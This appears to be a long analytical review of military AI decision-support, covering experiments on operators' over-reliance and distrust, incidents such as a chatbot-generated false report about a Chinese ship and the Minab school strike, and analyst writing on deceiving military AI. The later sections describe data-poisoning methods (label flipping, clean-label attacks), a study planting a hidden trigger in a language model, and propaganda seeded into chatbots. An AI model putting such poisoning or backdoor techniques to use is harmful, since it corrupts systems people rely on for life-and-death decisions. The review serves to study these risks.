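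Better estimates may not have led to better decisions. The researchers recorded casualties on both sides, but the published comparison covers only positions. The US Army later tried RAID in exercises with real soldiers at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey, where a company commander used it from a vehicle. Kott and Milks give no accuracy figures for those exercises.

### Over-reliance and distrust

The commander in a RAID game used the program in place of a staff. In most current systems, the operator is also supposed to catch the system's errors. The operator can fail by accepting a wrong recommendation or rejecting a right one. Researchers use the term "automation bias" for over-reliance on a machine and "algorithm aversion" for unwarranted distrust of it.

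Legal and ethical scholars have mostly worried about over-reliance. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, argues that they often assume over-reliance without experimental evidence. Press reports about Lavender, which the Israeli military used in Gaza, have added to the worry. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds checking each proposed target and was little more than "a stamp of approval", according to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026). The Israeli military disputes the reports' account of Lavender and describes it as a database for organising and cross-referencing intelligence. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a later Washington Post investigation and say the early reports of checks lasting only seconds are probably wrong.

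Distrusting a system can be as deadly as trusting it too much. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

The largest of these experiments found distrust of AI, although many people had expected over-reliance. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real decision-support system for targeting and used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting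 Processes*, participants assess intelligence about a target in a simulated scenario, and the intelligence comes from either an AI system or human analysts.

Shereshevsky reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from an AI system, especially when they expected heavy collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of over-reliance on the AI. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The study's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, is slightly more cautious. It says that explanations reduced the distrust and led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

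According to a reader's comment below Schneier's post, the explanation consisted of three items of source data, and approval was higher among men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary. A blog comment is weak evidence, but if it is accurate, one operator may approve a strike and another reject it on the same recommendation, for reasons unrelated to the reports.

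Participants in the experiments preferred human analysts, which is a mistake only if the AI system is at least as reliable. Those who suspected it was less reliable may have been right. Participants also knew that nobody would die if they approved a strike, and that researchers would see their answers. Shereshevsky describes the work as a single study with clear limitations.

Officers can trust a machine less than a person and still trust it too much. Suppose human analysts and a machine each recommend targets of which 60% are legitimate, and officers approve 90% of the analysts' recommendations and 80% of the machine's. Even if the officers approve every legitimate target the machine recommends, a quarter of the machine recommendations they approve will be wrong. To detect this over-reliance, researchers need to know which recommendations are right.

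### Cadets who received wrong advice

Kahn and colleagues used advice of this kind in a study of 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They surveyed the cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people of similar age from nine countries who had attended university and had done the same task in 2022.

Each participant used the taper of an aircraft's wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail to decide whether the aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, participants completed ten rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and part of the aircraft covered. In most rounds, the participant answered, received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers decided at random whether the advice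 was right.

The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. These are the results for AI advice:

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to over-reliance than the civilians and that distrust was much more common than over-reliance in both groups. The figures support the first conclusion much better than the second.

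The percentages in the table are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. In rounds with wrong advice, after adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%. These figures still understate the problem, because wrong advice can only mislead someone whose first answer was right. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time, while civilians were right 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing. If they did about as well in the easier rounds, wrong AI advice made cadets abandon roughly 10% of their right answers and civilians about 35% of theirs.

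The figures for rejected advice are harder to accept. The advice was right in about half (roughly 260) of the cadets' 516 rounds. Even by guessing, cadets would have initially chosen the right answer in half of those, and so agreed with the advice. That leaves at most about 130 rounds in which they could have rejected correct advice, but the table lists 229. The study defines following advice as switching to match it, so it probably recorded a rejection whenever cadets were right from the start and kept their answer. If so, the 44% is weak evidence of distrust, and its similarity to the civilians' 45% doesn't show that the groups were equally distrustful.

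It is also unclear why the cadets did better with wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and familiarity with AI helped, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets did know more about AI. But knowledge and experience of AI made no significant difference to whether someone followed wrong advice in an analysis that also controlled for trust in AI, practice scores, age and sex. Being a cadet still made a significant difference in that analysis. The groups also differed in nationality and survey year. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, in return for a small bonus in a course.

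The advice was right half the time however the instructions described the adviser. For a choice between two answers, it was therefore worthless, with a likelihood ratio of 1. Participants had no way of knowing this in advance. Cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when it was still in testing, but about equally often for AI and human advisers. (These rates come from the study's comparison of conditions. Its summary table gives an overall rate of 14%, and the study doesn't explain the difference.)

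Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' greater trust in a tested system as a sign that their trust was well calibrated. Trusting a tested system more is reasonable, but the cadets were responding to a description of the testing, not to results. A system may also have passed its tests in conditions unlike those in the field. The cadets' reluctance to change their answers helped them when the advice was worthless, but it would make them less accurate with an adviser that was right 95% of the time.

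### Labels on a gunner's screen

In an Australian experiment, even correct advice made no measurable difference. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers in August and September 2024 (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds while playing a gunner who protects colleagues with a remote-controlled weapon. The trainees could shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Each clip showed an unknown person carrying a gun, a camera or a phone. In some clips, the objects were labelled, correctly or incorrectly, to imitate an image recogniser.

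The labels had no statistically significant effect. Correct labels didn't clearly help the trainees, and incorrect ones didn't clearly mislead them.

The trainees' decisions left room for improvement. In one set of clips, seen at the higher resolution, the published coefficients imply that they decided correctly about 93% of the time when the person carried a rifle but only about 29% of the time when the person carried a camera. They must often have shot people holding cameras, and correct labels did little or nothing to prevent this.

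The researchers had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, which may have led the trainees to ignore them altogether. Dobos and colleagues also suggest that people prefer what they see for themselves to information from an unfamiliar machine. With only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

The clips came in two resolutions, and the labels had no significant effect at either, even though people might be expected to rely more on labels when they can't see well. In the set with the camera, the trainees made worse decisions at the lower resolution.

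### Why both findings may hold

The experiments and the reports about Lavender may both be accurate, because they concern people in different situations. West Point cadets and Australian trainees could look at the aircraft or the person and form their own opinion. An officer who receives a name from a system that searches intelligence databases can't tell by looking whether that person is a fighter. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* reports that Human Rights Watch analysed Israeli military publications and found methods that could link people to an armed group through shared chat groups or repeated changes of phone or address, though the exact inputs to Lavender are not public. Checking such a link properly could take hours, so an officer who has only minutes may have to accept or reject the system's output without any independent basis.

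Experience with a system probably matters too. The cadets were new to their adviser, and the survey took a median of 12 minutes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of over-reliance with automation that is always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. Officers who spoke about Lavender described an internal assessment that put its error rate at roughly one in ten. If that figure is right and errors occur at random, an officer who carefully checks ten recommendations has a 35% chance of finding nothing wrong, and may check the next ten less carefully. The same person could distrust a system in its first week and rely on it too much six months later. An adversary could exploit this by delaying a deception until the system has built up a good record. None of the three experiments followed people for long enough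 to test whether their reliance changes in this way.

Kahn and colleagues note that if an army's procedures call for more trust in a system than its accuracy justifies, harm can follow even if no individual operator is biased. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) similarly blames institutions that reward speed and apparent certainty over deliberation. Participants in experiments don't face this institutional pressure, because no commander questions them for approving too few targets.

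Scepticism also can't protect an operator from what the system leaves out. War on the Rocks distinguishes commanders who see several options and give too much weight to the recommended one from commanders whose options the system narrowed before they saw them. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment couldn't test whether people fail to act when a system gives no alert. If a recogniser trained on open fields misses a launcher under trees, it makes no recommendation, so even the most distrustful operator has nothing to question.

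### When the reports behind the advice are bad

None of these three experiments tested how people respond when a system's own reports get worse. *Black Box Warfare* varied the source of the information, the expected collateral damage and the amount of detail, according to its published descriptions. Kahn and colleagues varied how much of the aircraft participants could see, but not the information the AI supposedly worked from. They also left the harder rounds out of their main error rates because one of the three identifying features was completely hidden and participants couldn't check the advice. Those rounds are the closest to a good deception, which also leaves the operator no visible clue.

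The researchers also chose which errors to put in the advice and labels, and the true answer was often visible in the picture. Deception produces a different kind of error. If an adversary puts a plywood launcher beside a barn, the recogniser labels it a launcher, and an operator who checks the video sees a launcher too. The operator's judgement then doesn't independently confirm the label, because the same decoy has misled both the operator and the system. The cadets kept roughly 90% of their right answers when the AI gave wrong advice, but they could see those errors for themselves, so the rate can't be used to estimate how many deceptions an operator would catch.

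Explanations could even make a deception more effective. In *Black Box Warfare*, more detail made participants as willing to approve strikes based on information from the machine as on information from human officers. The detail is useful if it helps them judge whether the recommendation is sound. But if an adversary planted a decoy, a radio message and an informant's story, an explanation that lists all three will make a false recommendation look well supported, much as invented dates and news organisations made false claims more convincing to language models. Operators would be more likely to notice the deception if the explanation also included evidence the adversary didn't control, such as an older image of an empty yard or a fourth report that contradicts the other three.

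## Incidents and official accounts from systems in use

Unlike the experiments described so far, accounts of military AI in use come mostly from officials, many of them unnamed, who describe one case at a time and publish no data.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military. It stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. In September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed that the report was false and that an analyst had produced it with AI.

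Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* recounts the incident as four unnamed sources described it to CNN. An analyst at Special Operations Command received intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii and entered it into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the report and discovered how the analyst had made it. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

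None of the sources mentioned deliberate deception. The failure seems to have happened during fusion, when the chatbot combined several pieces of information and drew a wrong conclusion. It's hard to be more precise because CNN couldn't determine what the ship was carrying. The chatbot may have misread an entry on the manifest, matched the ship with an intercept about a different cargo, or invented a connection that no document contained. Better source material might prevent a misreading, but it wouldn't prevent an invented connection. It isn't clear from the published accounts whether the chatbot gave a confidence level with its answer, so the incident is evidence of lost accuracy but not of overconfidence.

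The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Putting a conclusion into a standard format adds no evidence for it, but Ynetnews points out that military decision-makers are used to treating documents in that format as reliable. Officials learned of the chatbot's role only when they examined the report, so the report probably didn't make it obvious. A reader who had seen the original chat might have asked which intercept mentioned nuclear components.

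Ynetnews attributes the misidentification to the chatbot, while The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes it to the analyst. Both may be right, since the chatbot could have produced the error and the analyst accepted it. It would help to know what the analyst asked. A question such as "could any of this cargo be used in a nuclear weapon?" is likely to get a yes, because many ordinary industrial goods could be.

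It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one, though the two may differ little. A former senior official quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* described the government's internal tools as "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, says in Daily Caller News Foundation's *More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* that nobody had designed the chatbot for targeting and that the analyst probably shouldn't have used it in this way. If he is right, the incident is weak evidence about specialised systems such as image recognisers, but stronger evidence about general-purpose chatbots, which the Pentagon is making available to about 3 million military and civilian staff. Intelligence experts cited by Hindustan Times say that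 the US government has no single standard for verifying what such tools produce.

The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, but the Daily Caller News Foundation attributes the story to the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon. The other accounts don't support that attribution. All the retellings go back to the same four people, so they don't count as separate confirmations.

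### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. An internal Pentagon investigation counted 123 dead children, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. A United Nations fact-finding mission put the total death toll at more than 150.

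The Pentagon has not released its investigation. Outsiders know about it only through officials who spoke to journalists. The officials' accounts largely agree about the data but disagree about AI.

The school's land had once belonged to an Iranian military compound. By the time of the strike, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the compound, and satellite images showed a playground and sports markings, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. An intelligence analyst noticed and recorded changes at the site in 2019, but used a tool that was not linked to the military's main database for developing targets. That database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Most accounts say only that the analyst flagged "changes", not that the analyst identified a school.

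The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising Los Angeles Times reporting, describes wider problems with the target database. The database dates from the 1980s, still depends heavily on manual entry, and has never been connected to at least two other intelligence databases. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. During the war in Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times without updating its entry, and the New York Times reported that the images they used were seven years old.

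In the terms used so far, this was a missing report. The US military had information that contradicted the database, but kept it where neither the targeting software nor its users would detect the contradiction. Repeated reviews helped little because a reviewer who starts from the old entry and old images isn't an independent source.

Confidence in an entry on a target list should depend on the entry's age. Suppose 2% of the sites on a list stop being military each year. If nobody updates the list, about 13% of the entries will be wrong after seven years and about 33% after 20. The 2% is invented, and the real figure would depend on the kind of site. But if any sites change use in this way, a seven-year-old classification is less likely to be correct than one made last week, and a list that displays both in the same way overstates the reliability of the older one.

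### What part AI played at Minab

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), published before the investigation's findings became public, cites former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign. They said the compound would have been a "deliberate target", which people select in advance using intelligence and satellite images, and had probably been on a list that the US compiled over decades. AI, by contrast, mostly helps to identify unknown or moving targets. Human reviewers would have looked at the target again in the last day or two before the strike. Software that compares old and new images pixel by pixel would normally have been used only if a reviewer had noticed something odd.

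Albergotti adds that AI probably would not have made this error, since an internet search could have found the school. That is plausible, but someone would have had to set up the search to look for schools.

Bloomberg later reported a larger role for AI. Officials said some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had relied too heavily on AI, especially Maven, and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. They also blamed cuts to civilian-protection staff and the order for an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to check targets. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Palantir responded that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

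If Bloomberg's sources are right, staff took the lack of a warning as a sign that the data was sound. That would be a different kind of over-reliance from the one researchers tested on cadets, because nobody had to accept a wrong recommendation. The inference works only if the software would probably have warned about bad data, and by Palantir's own account, finding such faults wasn't its responsibility. A source told Bloomberg that after the strike, the company built tools to re-examine intelligence and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers might have missed.

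Central Command had described the division of labour the other way round. Its spokesman, Timothy Hawkins, said that AI initially screened incoming data so that analysts could concentrate on higher-level analysis and verification (Manson, 2026, *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*). Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that people "will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (Democracy Now!, *Speeding Up the "Kill Chain"*). A person may well have made the final decision about Minab, but if the analysts were relying on the software to find stale data while the software's designers were relying on the analysts to find it, nobody was checking for it.

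The New Indian Express notes that the available reporting doesn't establish that an AI system independently decided to attack a school. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's language model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Nothing published shows that the school was one of them, or that Maven's ranking affected how carefully anyone checked the site.

American doctrine includes an optional step, target vetting, that checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. This step might have caught the error without any AI. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command carried it out.

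The accounts that blame people and those that blame AI are therefore easier to reconcile than their headlines suggest. People let the database become outdated, and staff then expected software to detect the errors. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger, because several news organisations describe the same unlinked note and anyone can see the changes in satellite images. The second claim relies on officials' descriptions of an unpublished document, and some of those officials may prefer to share the blame with a machine.

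The UN mission "found reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a second strike at Lamerd that killed 22 people. That standard of proof is lower than a criminal court's, and the finding isn't binding. The US denies the claims, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. The finding doesn't settle the argument about AI, because whether an attack was lawful is a separate question from which part of the targeting process failed.

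### A recogniser that was "confidently wrong"

Unlike the accounts of the ship and Minab, an older one gives a figure for a system's confidence. In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the original Defense One article, reports that the program did well at first, when it looked for a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor at an oblique angle. According to HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*, the testers then had it look for several missiles in data from another sensor, almost directly overhead. Its accuracy dropped to about 25%, while its confidence was 90%.

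"It was confidently wrong," Simpson said, according to Military Times. The low accuracy didn't surprise him. He was more worried that the program gave no sign of it.

If the program gave 90% confidence to every answer and 25% were right, its expected calibration error was 0.65. A commander who acted only on identifications with at least 90% confidence would have accepted three wrong ones for every right one. The images were probably good but of a kind that the program hadn't learned from. Nothing in the account suggests that they were noisy, contradictory or deceptive.

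The Air Force published no data, so the figures are hard to interpret. "25% accurate" could mean that the program found a quarter of the missiles, or that a quarter of the objects it identified were missiles. The 90% could be an average score for individual detections or an estimate of the program's overall success rate, as Defense One's headline implies. Nobody has said how many images the test used. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the account doesn't show which change lowered the accuracy.

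Retellings have made the case sound closer to combat than it was. Military Times says the program was 25% accurate "in real conditions", but Defense One describes a test. HotHardware also changes the type of missile, saying the program was looking for surface-to-air missiles.

The drop in accuracy is believable, since the radar recognisers in *ATRNet-STAR* also lost most of their accuracy at unfamiliar viewing angles. The high confidence is harder to generalise from, because language models often stay confident when their accuracy falls, but one of the drone detectors tested in fog did not. If Simpson's figures are right, a military recogniser can also stay confident as its accuracy falls.

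Bharat Patel, a former US defence official who worked on military AI, describes a similar problem in a system used in the field. In ChinaTalk's *Data is the Hard Part*, he says that Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind today's Maven system, began in 2017 with a large amount of data that didn't contain the relevant targets, so its models performed poorly in operation. The programme learned that it had to keep collecting relevant data. Patel gives no accuracy figures and doesn't say whether users could tell from the early models' scores that the models were performing poorly.

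### A search that finds only support

Andrew Moore, a former director of Google Cloud AI, became U.S. Central Command's first AI adviser in 2023 (U.S. Central Command, 2023). In an interview published in November 2026, he warned of an error that could occur even if every report were true and the software did exactly what its user asked. This account of the interview relies on *Centcom's Warning Shows the Danger of AI Is Evidence Made to Order*, a Persian-language article from Young Journalists Club, an Iranian state outlet. The outlet is openly hostile to the US military, so its paraphrase may not match Moore's wording or emphasis.

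In Moore's example, a soldier suspects a house in a civilian area and thinks a black pickup truck parked nearby may have a military connection. The soldier asks an AI system for evidence that supports the suspicion instead of testing it. Within seconds the system returns 15,000 items that seem to confirm it, but the house may still be the wrong one.

Thousands of supporting items can be weak evidence if the same search returns that many almost as often for other houses. Suppose the system holds millions of phone records and vehicle sightings, so a search returns at least 10,000 items for 95% of the houses that fighters use and 90% of the other houses in the district. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If fighters use 1 house in 100, a search that returns 15,000 items raises the probability that they use this house from 1% to about 1.05%.

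A fusion program that treated each item as separate evidence would reach a very different answer. Even if it gave every item a likelihood ratio of 1.01, multiplying 15,000 of them would raise the odds by a factor of more than 10^64. The Iranian article doesn't include this calculation, but it notes that many of the items may depend on a single original source or on one another.

A staff could test for this error with little effort by running the same search on ten neighbouring houses. If those searches also return thousands of items each, the first result means little. The staff could also ask the system for evidence that the house is civilian. Moore recommends that people examine the chain of evidence and look for independent sources before they decide, and he told Federal News Network in October that AI's speed should give them more time for judgement.

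Moore described a hypothetical case, and nobody has reported a strike that went wrong in this way. But the mechanism doesn't depend on any particular model. A more capable system might make the problem worse by finding more links between a house and a suspicion, unless it also reported contrary evidence without being asked. The Chinese ship could be an example if the analyst asked the chatbot for signs of nuclear cargo, but the public accounts don't include the question.

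### Deception in the field

No one reported an adversary trying to fool the software in any of these cases. The school at Minab operated openly, the Air Force changed its own sensor, and the soldier in Moore's example misleads himself. The cases are therefore little help in judging what an adversary can gain with false reports.

Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that, by one Ukrainian drone developer's estimate, camouflage limits automatic targeting to fewer than half of targets. It is unclear what happens with the rest. A drone that finds nothing loses the operator time, but the operator knows that the search failed, whereas a drone that locks onto a farm vehicle may kill someone. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said that it leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator, mainly to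 avoid hitting civilians. Patel lists camouflage, deception, electronic warfare and poisoned data as methods an adversary could use, but he presents them as threats to test against and doesn't document a case.

Confirming a case of deception would take evidence that the adversary planted something false, that this made the system's output wrong, and that someone acted on the output. A missile crater beside a plywood launcher isn't enough, because a human analyst watching the same video might also have mistaken the launcher for a real one. Confirmation would require the system's records and, ideally, a judgement that a person made from the same images without seeing the system's label.

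Usually no one has all three. The army that built the decoy knows it was false but can't see the other side's software, while the army that fired has the software's records but may have logged the strike as a success. Each also has a reason to keep quiet if it finds out, because announcing a successful trick would end its usefulness and admitting to being fooled would invite more tricks. So the lack of a well-documented case is weak evidence that deception of fielded systems is rare.

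### Secrecy and selection

The same problem affects the other kinds of failure, though less severely. The public hears about an error when its consequences are too obvious to hide, as at Minab, or when someone who knows about it talks to a journalist, as with the Chinese ship. The public would probably not hear about a strike on an empty barn that the system misidentified as a weapons store, or about a launcher that the system missed, unless the launcher later fired.

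This makes it impossible to calculate an error rate from the known cases. If 1% of the roughly 13,000 American strikes on Iran, or 130, hit the wrong target and the public learned of one such error in 100, it would hear of about one. It would also hear of about one if only 0.1% of the strikes, or 13, hit the wrong target and it learned of one error in ten, even though the true number of errors would be ten times smaller.

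Reporting of successes is also selective. Officials publish the number of targets and the hours saved, which they know immediately and which reflect well on the system. Checking whether the system identified each target correctly takes longer and requires someone willing to investigate.

The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 staff to nine early in 2025, and those who remain say they aren't allowed to investigate incidents such as Minab, according to The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*, which draws on reporting by The Intercept. Central Command's own civilian-harm team is down to one person. A defence official told The Intercept that Maven provides a "better layer of protection" for civilians, a claim that such a team could have helped to check. The Young Journalists Club also cites an October 2026 report by the Government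 Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found that only three of ten authorised posts for responsible AI in the Pentagon's central AI office had been filled by February. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, question whether the department can still evaluate systems before deploying them.

Secrecy also lets sources choose the explanation they prefer. Officers who fear discipline may stress the software's part in a failure, while people who run or sell the software may stress the officers' part. Bloomberg's sources said some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the US had hit the school. The investigation was still secret months later, so readers have had to compare leaks, and the first leaks they see tend to shape the argument.

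The most important missing evidence is a comparison with human staffs. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, argued in 2021 that AI could eventually reduce civilian deaths. The Daily Caller News Foundation reports that he cited an analysis that blamed misidentified targets for roughly half of the civilian casualties it examined from American operations in Afghanistan, which would leave much room for improvement. But no one has published an equivalent figure for strikes that American forces planned with AI, so it isn't known whether those strikes are better or worse than ones planned without it.

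Shabibi (2026) attempted an outside comparison for Somalia, where the US military used early versions of Maven. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, he found that civilian harm rose when the US military began using AI in targeting there, and he found no evidence that AI reduced it. His article for The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, contrasts this with advocates' claims that Maven has made targeting more accurate. The finding fairly challenges those claims, but it doesn't show that Maven caused the additional deaths, because the number of strikes, the rules for approving them and the enemy's tactics can all change in the same years as the software. Separating these causes would require comparing strikes planned with Maven against similar strikes planned without it, and only the military has the records to do that.

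## What official documents and analysts say about deceiving military AI

No public case confirms that an enemy has fooled a decision-support system in the field, so most writing about the threat comes from officials, officers and analysts who expect it to happen. Their documents are good evidence of what armed forces intend, what worries them and which safeguards they have on paper, but poor evidence of whether a deception would work or a safeguard would stop it.

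### More data, more ways in

Bresnick and Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, an article for the national-security site Lawfare, argue that the spread of military AI gives adversaries a reason to attack data as well as bases and ships. Decision-support systems generally work better with more data, so armed forces have an incentive to combine their own sensor readings and secret intelligence with commercial and open sources. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list social media feeds and purchased data among the usual inputs, and they consider the ability to take in new kinds of data quickly during an operation a basic function of such a system. Bresnick and Probasco warn, however, that a system becomes more exposed as it holds more data. An army cannot guard other people's websites as it guards its own radar, and AI makes forged documents and synthetic images easier to produce.

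The risk of drawing on a corrupt source grows quickly with the number of sources. As a rough illustration, if an adversary has a 1% chance of corrupting each source, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is corrupt is about 10% with ten sources and about 83% with 179, the number that Maven drew on at the US command for the Middle East in 2024.

One corrupt source needn't spoil an assessment if enough reliable ones cover the same area. A staff has most reason to add a commercial feed where the army's own sensors have no coverage, but the feed is also riskiest there.

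Bresnick and Probasco illustrate the risk with the Chinese ship that American forces nearly boarded. The case supports their point that mixing secret and public data can go badly wrong, but not the point about corruption, because no published account suggests that an adversary planted anything.

They also argue that deception may harm people outside the war. An army that corrupts an opponent's data to fool a targeting system may also cause economic losses, civilian deaths and escalation. Suppose it falsifies positions in a commercial ship-tracking feed to hide its own vessels. Merchant captains who use the same feed will see the false positions too, and two ships may collide. Or the enemy's software may mistake a neutral tanker for a warship, and the resulting strike may bring a third country into the war.

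RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British Foreign Office, notes that researchers studying AI and strategic stability have mostly assumed that the AI works, and have paid little attention to what happens when somebody disrupts it. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, written in partnership with the office of NATO's chief scientist, concludes that AI creates no fundamentally new kind of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks. In its view, the consequences grow as commands depend more on AI, and escalation will depend on the damage done, whether or not AI was involved. These conclusions rest on expert interviews, a workshop and scenario exercises, so they record what well-informed people expect. They are also compatible with Bresnick and Probasco's argument. Falsifying a ship's position is an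 old trick, but software can now put the false position on a target list within minutes.

### Plans and attempts to mislead an opponent's AI

American writers discuss attack as well as defence. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, an article from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war institute at West Point, treats covert corruption of an adversary's AI as an option for the United States and predicts that others will try the same against American systems. The methods include label flipping, which attaches wrong labels to training images, and clean-label attacks, which alter the images but leave the labels correct, so a person checking the labels finds nothing wrong. The article is not a statement of policy, nor is it evidence that anyone has carried out such an attack.

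An attack on training data has to happen long before the battle, but one success can affect every later answer. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a language model, regardless of the model's size. The trigger made the model produce gibberish, which an operator would notice at once. An adversary would much prefer a trigger that made the model identify launchers as trailers, but the experiment doesn't show that such a trigger would be as easy to plant.

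According to Breaking Defense, Jennifer Swanson, a US Army official responsible for data and software, told a conference that she didn't think the Army's data was poisoned "now", but that in a war with a near-equal opponent the Army would have to know precisely what the threats were. Her remark shows that the Army takes the threat seriously. It is weaker evidence that the data is clean, because an official would have the same impression after a successful clean-label attack.

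Evidence about China is more indirect. *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US defence department institute in Hawaii, describes a Chinese doctrine of "intelligentized warfare" that puts AI into command, information processing and planning. Chinese military analyses also emphasise data fusion. The paper doesn't describe a Chinese plan to deceive American software. An army that relies on fusion has good reason to study how fusion fails, in its own systems and in others', but this is an inference from an American account of what China wants its own software to do.

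The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, has tried to make AI models reproduce Russian propaganda, according to a study in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cited by ExecutiveGov. Researchers at the Atlantic Council later found that popular chatbots cite web addresses linked to the network. These citations prove that the planted text reached the chatbots, but not that the chatbots repeated its claims as true or that soldiers acted on them. Still, the Pentagon gives its staff commercial language models through a platform called GenAI.mil, which had 1.5 million daily users in June 2026 according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. Planted text that reaches the public versions of these models may therefore reach military users as well.

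### Whether AI favours the deceiver

Some analysts expect AI to make deception harder. A plywood launcher that fools a camera may not fool a thermal sensor or a radar, and a program can compare all three far faster than a human staff can. If a decoy fools the camera 90% of the time, the thermal sensor 50% and the radar 30%, and the sensors' errors are independent, it fools all three only 13.5% of the time. The deceiver can add a heater and sheet metal to mimic a real launcher's heat and radar signature, but this makes each decoy more expensive.

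Requiring all three sensors to agree also makes real launchers easier to hide. If each sensor detects a real launcher 80% of the time, the system will report 51% of them. If the adversary then finds a covering that cuts the radar's detection rate to 20%, the system will report only 13%, even though the other two sensors work as well as before. Reporting a launcher when any one sensor detects it makes hiding much harder, but the system will then accept the decoy 96.5% of the time. Weighing the reports by likelihood ratio avoids both extremes, but there is still a tradeoff between missing real launchers and accepting decoys.

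The dispute also matters for nuclear strategy. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who fear that a rival's progress towards superintelligent AI could create an opportunity for a disarming first strike. Such a strike would require finding nearly all of an enemy's nuclear weapons among any decoys the enemy had built. Lonergan contrasts their view with the caution of Edward Geist, a RAND researcher.
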